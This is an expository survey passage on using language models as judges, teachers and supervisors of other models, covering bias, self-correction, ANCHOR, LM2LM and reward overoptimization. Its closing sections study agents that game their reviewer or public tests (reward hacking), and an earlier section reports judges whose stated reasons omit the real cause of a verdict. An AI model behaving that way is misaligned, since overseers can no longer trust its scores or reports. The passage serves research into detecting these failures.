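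The probability a model judge gives its verdict partly predicts whether a cue will reverse it. In most tests, the cue reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9, so a developer could send low-probability verdicts to a second judge. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

### Why an audit from July still finds an order effect

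Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the answers. This seems hard to reconcile with the 1 to 6 in the table.

Some of the difference comes from how changed verdicts were counted. MiniMax's 14.7% is a raw figure, so it includes any verdicts that would have changed on a repeat with nothing moved. Counted the same way, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15% of their verdicts in the October comparison, but they also changed about 9% when nothing had moved. The deduction for such changes would probably be smaller for MiniMax, because the audit used a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable.

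The test sets also differ. The audit used LLMBar, 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, while Lukassen and colleagues measured position bias on 439 ordinary questions. If misleading pairs produce more close calls, answer order can change more verdicts. The choice of judge also matters. In the audit, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges generally changed fewer. In the October comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed only 5% and 4%, even before the deduction. Nobody has run the same judges on both sets, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

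Older open models can be far more sensitive to the order of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers were swapped. For Gemma the figure was 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain rates this high, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

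The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judge calls and discards any real preference on the tied pairs. But it is better than always showing the new version second to a judge with a strong position bias, which consistently biases the gate for or against change.

### Does a judge favour its own work?

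A model judge that usually prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. How often it picks its own answers doesn't show which explanation is right. Three studies from 2026 tried to control for answer quality, each in a different way.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two outside models scored the answers of 20 others, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with ones rated equal, seeing each pair in both orders. The baseline was how often the same judge firmly chose a given answer when neither was its own.

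Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight leaned towards their own answers, nine leaned away, and three were close to neutral. The scoring is the weak point, because if the two outside models missed something good about LongCat's answers, LongCat's accurate judgment would look like self-preference.

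Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They studied families of models, and no model judged its own output. In the table, "support" is the share of comparisons that an answer won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
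| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

All four judges favored their own model family after allowing for the strength of its answers. Directly comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading because it ignores differences in strength. The Qwen judge seems strongly biased on that comparison, giving Qwen 62.0% and the other families 46.0% on average, while the Yi judge seems fair, giving Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest, and after adjusting for this, the two judges favored their own families equally.

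Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable.

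Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference on material that contained none of the models' own wording. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections without being told who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. The remaining average self-preference was 0.003 points, though individual judges varied a good deal around it.

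Ten model judges scored selections labelled with who had made them, but half the labels were false. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. In a further test on research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

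These results suggest that a model doesn't reliably favour its own ideas, but that familiar wording and a statement of authorship can each affect its verdict. A system that uses one model as both proposer and inspector should at least leave authorship out of the review prompt. Chae and colleagues didn't test whether leaving it out is enough when the inspector might recognise the writing.

### What unstable judges do to a score over many rounds

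Suppose every version of an agent answers the same 100 questions, and a judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The agent's score is the number of comparisons it wins. This score can change for several reasons even when the agent hasn't improved.

The five 2026 judges in the October comparison changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when they judged the same ordinary question twice. If nine verdicts out of 100 change, each equally likely to go either way, the score typically moves by about three points, the square root of nine. With 1,000 questions and the same rate of change, it typically moves by about one point. A greedy gate will still keep some useless changes to the agent because they scored well by chance.

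Rewording the judge's prompt can shift every later score in the same direction. The shift was drastic for GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's experiment on code review. In a more limited check, Yang, Hou and Yang found that judges from different families kept the same ranking under different prompts, and that stronger judges were more stable. Typed decision models changed about 5% of their verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues changed only the layout, moving the same text into separate fields.

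Replacing the judge can change the scores much more. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the scores two of the judges gave to the same answers.

| Model that answered | Score from GPT-5.2 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
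| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.20 | 9.88 | 1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.90 | 8.58 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.09 | 7.16 | 1.07 |

If a developer switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash between rounds, a greedy gate would accept almost any change that came next. After the opposite switch, it might reject every change for a long time, because no new version could match the old record. Subtracting a constant from the new scores wouldn't fix this, since the score increases differ and the top place changes from GPT-5.2 to Gemini, so the new judge has to rescore the old versions.

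Asking more questions reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that consistently scores half a point too high. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the MT-Bench scores.

Upgrading a judge to a newer or larger version doesn't necessarily make it better. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a reliable gain only between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and only on two of the sets. None of the MiniMax upgrades reliably changed accuracy. The verdicts may still have changed, because two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs. A score tracked across the upgrade would then change too.

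### Reasons that leave out the cause

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a judge's explanations will show a developer why a score jumped. The researchers asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025, then swapped the labels.

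On 100 pairs of factual explanations, swapping which answer was marked as new moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer with that label, and GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing moved by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual pairs, but its choices still moved by 32 points. Labels saying that an expert, a person or a language model had written the answer also affected verdicts, and the models almost never mentioned these labels in their reasons.

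The explanations in this experiment seemed to support the verdicts, which makes the problem harder to detect than an open contradiction would be. Over many rounds, a log could list clarity or correctness as the reason for every accepted change when the real cause was a date in the file header. Swapping or removing the suspected label and asking again is a better test than reading the explanation.

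### Why panels help less than expected

Developers often try to solve these problems by asking several judges and following the majority. In theory this works very well. If *n* judges (an odd number) are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. For three judges, this is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would give a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and five would reach 94.2%.

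But judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, the average of *n* votes has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of a single vote. That is the variance one would get from this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

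Yang, Hou and Yang measured the correlations on LLMBar by running the same model several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.

| Panel | Measured ρ | Effective number of judges in a panel of five | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one Qwen3 model | 0.944 to 0.972 | 1.02 to 1.05 | 1.03 to 1.06 |
| Repeated runs of one MiniMax model | 0.664 to 0.706 | 1.31 to 1.37 | 1.42 to 1.51 |

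Taking a vote over five runs of a Qwen3 judge is barely more useful than running it once, because voting can correct only the mistakes that vary from run to run.

The effective number describes an average of votes. Yang, Hou and Yang used a beta-binomial model to predict how often the majority is right. In this model, some pairs are easier for the judge than others. For five votes that are each 80% accurate and have a correlation of 0.7, it predicts that the majority will be right 80.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% if the votes were independent. On LLMBar, the model's predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8.

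In the audit, majority voting improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only slightly. One run was right on 46.3% of pairs, a majority of three runs on 47.5%, and a majority of five on 48.2%. Because this judge is wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse in the audit than they would have if their members' errors were independent, much as the eight security reviewers in the previous section shared more misses than expected. The October comparison suggests one reason, since typed decision models and 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. An angry tone that misleads one member of a panel will probably mislead the others.

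Panels are better at evening out differences in strictness. Zhu and colleagues rotated five judges through the questions so that each scored an equal share, then compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all the judges' scores combined. With five scores per question, a single judge put the wrong model first 51% of the time, while the rotation did so 20% of the time with the same number of calls. Rotation would not remove a bias that all five judges share, because the combined ranking also contains it.

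Debate between judges has produced larger gains, but they are hard to interpret. In the audit, Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 exchanged arguments before giving a final verdict. The pair's accuracy rose 24 points from the first round to 89.7%, about the same as the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. The weaker judge may have deferred to the stronger one. Some of the gain may also be an artefact, because the software counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first answer and didn't record how often this happened.

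## When does a model teacher's feedback improve a learner, and when does it make it worse?

A teacher's mistake can affect every change the learner proposes afterward, while an inspector's mistake affects only the proposed change it is judging. The damage depends partly on whether the teacher provides written critique, reward scores, training tasks or training settings. A learner can in principle disregard a bad critique, but not a bad reward, because training adjusts its weights to earn more of that reward.

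### Rewards from a model

The best-known early use of AI feedback in training is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences replaced human labels of harmlessness in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This stage became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

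In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the resulting preferences. The updated model then repeats the process, so both its answers and its judgments can improve. This removes the need for a separate teacher, but if the model consistently overrates one kind of answer, nothing else in the loop corrects the error.

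### When repeated correction helps

Suppose a learner answers a set of questions and revises its answers after each round of feedback. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability *c*, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability *e*. If a share *a* of the answers is right before the round, the share afterward is:

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The round helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, so (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *ae*. Rearranged, the condition is:

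*c*/*e* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Accuracy stops changing when the two sides are equal, which happens at *a*\* = *c*/(*c* + *e*). After *t* rounds, a learner that started at *a*₀ has reached:

*a*ₜ = *a*\* + (1 − *c* − *e*)ᵗ(*a*₀ − *a*\*)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). With *c* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.05, the limit is 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to that limit.

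| Round | Learner that starts at 60% | Learner that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The feedback is equally good in both columns, but out of 100 answers, the stronger learner has only 10 wrong ones to fix and 90 right ones to spoil. The first round therefore fixes two and spoils 4.5. At 90% accuracy, a learner benefits from this teacher only if it spoils fewer than 2.2% of its right answers per round. At 99% accuracy, the threshold is 0.2%.

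Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured these two rates for seven models on three sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Each model corrected its own answers, with no outside teacher. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini broke even. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only the models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided a loss.

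That boundary is ten times lower than the *e* in the example, but it would be higher for a model that fixed more of its wrong answers. By the formula, a model with 90% accuracy that breaks even at 0.5% fixes only about 4.5% of its wrong answers per round.

Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify an answer before revising it. The share of right answers it made wrong fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The gain was small, so the model was evidently still poor at fixing its wrong answers. Liu and Meng suspect that improving this requires training.

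The formula assumes that *c* and *e* stay constant, which they often don't. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 times the rate of stronger ones, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder. The limit may therefore fall as a learner improves. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) similarly found that, in code, whether GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a failed attempt depended overwhelmingly on the task. If early rounds fix the easy failures, a value of *c* measured in the first round will overstate how useful later rounds are.

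The spoiling rate can also rise. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), open-ended answers improved quickly at first, but then drifted in meaning, and more of the right ones turned wrong. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed in either direction. Accuracy on both generally levelled off after one or two rounds. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which arrived at the same two rates independently of Liu and Meng, therefore leaves open whether rates measured on some tasks predict results on others.

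### Why a good inspector can be a bad teacher

A teacher that comments only on answers it thinks are wrong has to detect an error before the learner can fix it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the two rates accordingly:

*c* = (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those that the learner repairs)

*e* = (share of right answers flagged) × (share of those that the learner breaks)

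In the first line, the first factor is the inspector's TNR; in the second, it is 1 − TPR. The hypothetical inspector from the first section would flag 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the learner repaired 30% of the flagged wrong answers and broke half of the flagged right ones, *c* would be 0.21, *e* would be 0.05, and accuracy would tend to 81%.

GPT-4o with Jin and Chen's full prompt rejected nearly all the buggy MBPP functions, but also 88% of the correct ones. With the same repair and breakage rates as before, *c* would be 0.30, *e* would be 0.44, and accuracy would tend to 41%. A default-reject gate could use this reviewer safely but would lose most good changes. A learner that acted on the reviewer's comments would damage working code.

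Detecting an error also helps little if the learner doesn't know the right answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* reports that flagging claims without supplying a reference value didn't raise accuracy. A model that never learned an obscure fact about a material will usually give another wrong answer when told its first one is wrong.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, but it found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model succeeded on general tasks.

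Changing the rule for when to act on a model's doubts doesn't necessarily help. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked nine sampled responses in each round and kept revising if they judged any, most or all of them wrong, depending on the rule. Repeated revision still mostly broke more answers than it fixed. This small test paired an inspector with a reviser, but the same model filled both roles.

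### Choosing what a learner studies

A teacher can also help by selecting the learner's training data rather than commenting on its answers. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept the pages that the classifier scored highly. Training on these pages instead of unfiltered data raised scores by 12% on MMLU and 24% on ARC, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

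An occasional wrong rating does little harm here, because one page is a tiny part of the training data. Consistently low ratings for a useful kind of page would do much more harm, because the learner would see few pages of that kind.

### ANCHOR: a supervisor for agents that set their own tasks

Some learners invent their own training tasks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, added an outside model to two such systems, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero. Each has a task proposer and a solver, which train together:

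1. The task proposer writes a problem with a reference answer, and a validator discards unsuitable problems.
2. The solver plans, reasons and gives an answer.
3. A verifier runs the code and marks the answer right or wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. The reward favours right answers and tasks near the limit of the solver's ability.

ANCHOR's supervisor can review the problem and its reference answer, the solver's plan and reasoning, the final answer, and the verifier's results. Feedback on the verifier's results consists of pass and fail statistics for the whole batch. For the other phases, the supervisor writes a comment and returns "continue" or "retry". It is allowed to point out a fault but not to supply corrected code. A model then condenses the comments into a few recurring problems and merges them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that both agents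 read in later steps.

The supervisor is both a teacher and an inspector. It can ask for another attempt, but it doesn't set the reward or decide whether to keep a weight update. Under its instructions, it must ask for a retry when there are security problems, but it may pass work that is safe but poorly reasoned.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B reviewed every phase of every step. Shi and colleagues compared ANCHOR with the original systems and with versions that received ANCHOR's rules for the agent in a fixed prompt, without feedback. Each table cell gives the results for the original system, the fixed prompt and ANCHOR, in that order. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better. Resistance is the share of test cases in which the agent avoids reward hacking.

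| System | Code | Mathematics | Attack success | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 51.5 / 51.8 / 52.3 | 26.5 / 26.3 / 26.0 | 24.1 / 23.5 / 22.5 | 58.5 / 56.1 / 58.5 |
| AZR-7B | 46.8 / 46.6 / 46.1 | 41.5 / 41.7 / 43.4 | 19.7 / 19.6 / 19.1 | 36.6 / 41.5 / 46.3 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 59.5 / 59.7 / 61.0 | 39.1 / 38.9 / 37.5 | 21.1 / 19.7 / 16.2 | 53.7 / 58.5 / 61.0 |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 64.8 / 65.0 / 65.1 | 43.0 / 42.8 / 43.4 | 15.6 / 15.0 / 13.9 | 65.9 / 68.3 / 70.7 |
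| R-Zero-4B | 55.0 / 54.8 / 56.3 | 39.1 / 39.3 / 37.3 | 16.0 / 14.1 / 10.0 | 29.3 / 39.0 / 53.7 |
| R-Zero-8B | 65.5 / 65.3 / 64.6 | 44.7 / 44.8 / 44.9 | 12.8 / 11.2 / 7.9 | 34.1 / 43.9 / 73.2 |

ANCHOR had little effect on ability. Compared with the original systems, code scores rose in four cases and fell in two, mathematics scores rose in three and fell in three, and no score moved by as much as two points. Each score is an average of three evaluation runs, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

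The safety results are better. Attack success fell in all six systems, although in AZR-Coder-3B the supervisor reversed only a small part of the increase from self-play. That model's attack success was 15.6% before self-play, 24.1% after ordinary self-play and 22.5% with ANCHOR.

The resistance scores come from only 41 test cases, so each case is worth 2.4 points. The three larger AZR systems gained only two to four cases each. R-Zero-8B's gain of 16 cases, or 39 points, is much more convincing. The supervisor's instructions mention unnecessary compensation as a sign of reward hacking, and the test's customer-service cases tempt an agent to give unjustified refunds, so the instructions and the test overlap. But only two of R-Zero-8B's 16 extra cases were in customer service, so this overlap probably doesn't explain most of its gain.

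Shi and colleagues removed one phase of feedback at a time from AZR-Coder-7B and R-Zero-8B to see which phases mattered. Feedback on the verifier's results depended least on the supervisor's own opinion, and removing it lowered performance the most, by an average of 14.3%. Removing feedback on reasoning lowered it by 6.2%, on tasks by 5.2%, on plans by 3.1%, and on final answers by 1.7%.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex check samples of the supervisor's comments from three training runs, and it judged between 87% and 96% of them correct. This check didn't measure how many problems the supervisor had missed. In one published log entry, the supervisor ordered a retry because a plan described the same function in two incompatible ways. This looks like a false alarm, because the entry seems to combine two separate attempts.

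Reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit, and two stronger supervisors produced only modest further gains. The supervisor added at most about two minutes to an average training step, but it also occupied four of the server's eight GPUs for every model except the 14B one.

### LM2LM: learning from predicted experiments

ANCHOR's tasks take little compute to check because the verifier only runs a short program. Checking a change to a training recipe takes far more because it requires training a model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that using real experiments to reward 25,600 proposals would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of the experiments with predictions.

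1. The researchers run 100 real experiments on small language models and record the results.
2. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a model, its training budget and some past results, and suggests eight changes to the recipe.
3. GPT-6 Sol reads the recorded experiments and predicts each suggestion's gain, meaning how far it would lower the model's validation loss, its error on text held back from training.
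4. Reinforcement learning makes suggestions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward also discourages invalid or repeated suggestions and favours variety.
5. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers carry out about 30 of the highest-rated suggestions and add the real results to the predictor's records.

The whole process used 200 real experiments. GPT-6 Sol's weights never changed, so it could improve only by reading new results.

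The researchers then trained models to test four suggestions from each proposer in each of 78 new situations. Sixty situations involved autoregressive models, which write text from left to right, and 18 involved diffusion models, which fill in hidden words. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. "Harmful" is the share of suggestions that made the model worse.

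| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Harmful | Diffusion: average gain | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same model with 300 records to read | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records to read | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

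On average, the learner ended up making better suggestions than its teacher. But about two in five of its suggestions for autoregressive models were harmful, so a system that used it would still need a gate.

LM2LM's results also vary widely between model families. It gained 67.58 on Qwen3 models but lost 1.89 on NanoChat, a small open model family from Andrej Karpathy. GPT-6 Sol with 300 records gained 0.74 on NanoChat and did better than LM2LM in all 17 situations. Without Qwen3, LM2LM's average for autoregressive models falls to 4.42, which is still higher than the best alternative's 3.09.

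LM2LM cost about $56,100, including reinforcement learning, while collecting the 300 records for GPT-6 Sol cost $60,000. But GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on autoregressive models without any records, so the cheapest alternative was to use it without running experiments.

### What happens when the predictor is wrong

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer with a predictor that never received new results. At step 16, the predictor ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 72% of the time. By step 128, this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance. Of the suggestions it encouraged, the share that were actually below average for their group rose from 18% to 55%, so training was by then making bad suggestions more common.

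One reason is that the learner changes what the teacher has to judge. Reinforcement learning favours suggestions that the predictor overrates, and the original records may not cover them. Lin and colleagues had the predictor score the same suggestions from step 96 with the original and the updated records. It ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

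One example is a NanoChat change that altered how much text the model processes between weight updates. The original records contained no example of it, and the predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, when its real value was about −1.46. Without new results, the proposer was including the change in 79% of its NanoChat suggestions by step 64. In the normal version of LM2LM, the first round of real experiments tested the change seven times, and it made the model worse in five of them. The predictor then scored it at −1.66, and the change's share of suggestions fell to 8%.

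Real experiments can mislead the predictor too. Another version of LM2LM tested randomly chosen suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones. One test happened to show a 1.43% improvement from an unusual change to OLMo models, and the predictor began to reward that change. The change eventually appeared in 53% of the proposer's suggestions for new OLMo situations, where it did harm on average. The random version gained only 10.84 on autoregressive models overall.

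A predictor that started with 200 records and received no updates did better, with a gain of 14.76. The advantage of testing the highest-rated suggestions was therefore fairly small for the same number of experiments. This advantage may grow with longer training, as the proposer moves further from the original records.

### Can models choose hyperparameters better than classical search?

The evidence so far favours classical search when the possible settings are known in advance. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested this with autoresearch, Karpathy's open-source loop in which an agent tunes a small language model by editing its training code. All methods had the same compute budget.

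The classical methods included CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES draws trial settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the settings that worked. TPE models where good and bad settings tend to lie, and tries new ones that look more like the good group. Both consistently beat the LLM agents when every method searched the same set of options. Avoiding settings that ran out of memory mattered more than trying a wide variety. Agents that could edit the code freely needed larger models to compete.

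The LLM agents had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials. CMA-ES stores this information in its distribution, but it has no background knowledge about training. A hybrid called Centaur gives an LLM the distribution's centre, spread and shape, and achieved the best result in the experiments. The hybrid beat every purely classical or purely LLM-based method even with an LLM of only 0.8 billion parameters.

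LM2LM doesn't settle whether a specially trained proposer would do better than classical search, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare the two. But their experiments show why general advice about hyperparameters is risky. Changing how the learning rate falls towards the end of training helped in all 15 earlier runs on OLMo-3 models, but in only one of eight on Marin models.

Chance can also make a setting look better than it is. Lin and colleagues trained each reference model three times with the same recipe. For the autoregressive models used in the final tests, the standard deviation of the loss ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0056 bits per byte. An apparent gain of 0.005 would be well outside the noise for the NanoChat model but within it for one of the OLMo-3 models. Of LM2LM's suggestions for autoregressive models, 50.8% lowered the loss by more than two standard deviations.

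A teacher that follows noisy results may recommend a setting in one round and reverse itself in the next. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which treats a model's self-correction as a control system, proposes measuring how often such a process overshoots or oscillates. But a low rate of reversal can also be a bad sign. In LM2LM, the updated predictor correctly reversed its assessment of the NanoChat change after seven real experiments, while the predictor that received no new results kept rewarding it.

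## What happens when an agent is optimised against its own reviewer?

An inspector's error rate describes the proposals it was measured on. An agent that keeps only what the inspector approves soon stops producing proposals like those, because each round builds on the ones that scored well. A proposal can score well because it is good or because the inspector is wrong about it, and a long search finds both kinds. Reward hacking can start this way without the agent intending to deceive.

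Even a yes-or-no verdict has this weakness. The hypothetical inspector from the first section rejects 70% of bad changes. Suppose an agent rewrites a bad change after every rejection, and each version has an independent 30% chance of approval. The change gets through within five attempts 83% of the time, and within ten 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an inspector that rejects one version for a sound reason will often reject the next for the same reason. But an agent that reads the objections can also make approval more likely with each rewrite.

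### How selection finds the inspector's mistakes

Best-of-*n* selection is the simplest kind of optimisation. A system generates *n* candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates then has an average score of 3.55, but an average quality of only 1.77. The rest is error in the candidate's favour. Selection exaggerates the gain in this case, but it still helps.

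The result changes if the inspector has a rare blind spot. Suppose a flaw makes it give a score of 10 to one candidate in 1,000, even though that candidate is of average quality.

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.60 |
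| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Every row of the table uses the same inspector. A test on 300 random candidates would miss its flaw about three times in four, but a search through 10,000 candidates almost always selects one that exploits it. The score rises with each row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Best-of-*n* selects an exploit only if one turns up by chance. Reinforcement learning and self-modification also change what the agent proposes next, so an exploit that works once can become common. The overrated NanoChat change in LM2LM spread this way.

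### When the score and the quality part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, they fitted the gold score with

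*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the model's output from its starting point. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger proxies generally did better.

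A developer who relies on a model's judgment usually has no gold score, and so can't see when performance peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a step as over-optimisation if the proxy score rises while independently assessed performance falls. It also notes that an exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the proxy score without affecting quality. It subtracts the original gap between the two scores from the current gap to distinguish a judge that was always generous from one that the agent has learned to exploit. If a judge overrated the first version of an agent by 5 points and overrates the current one by 12, 7 points of the gap appeared during optimisation. This only works if both scores are on the same scale.

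LM2LM had an independent measure of this kind because Lin and colleagues could run real experiments. Through these experiments, they found that the predictor without new results had become worse than chance.

Tests that run code are harder to game than a reviewer's opinion, but agents still exploit their gaps. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of *SpecBench* (2026), analysed thousands of runs in which an agent repeatedly improved a piece of code. The agent saw only the public tests, while a more realistic set stayed hidden. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU kernels (the small programs that do a model's arithmetic), the score on the public tests improved but the score on the hidden tests didn't. The figure was 46.8% for competitive-programming problems from ALE-Bench. This pattern was more common in longer searches, rising from 26.4% of optimisations after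 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The researchers also had the agents criticise their own work, either at random points or after a sudden jump in the score. This cut hacking on the kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It made no consistent difference on ALE-Bench and increased hacking in some settings.

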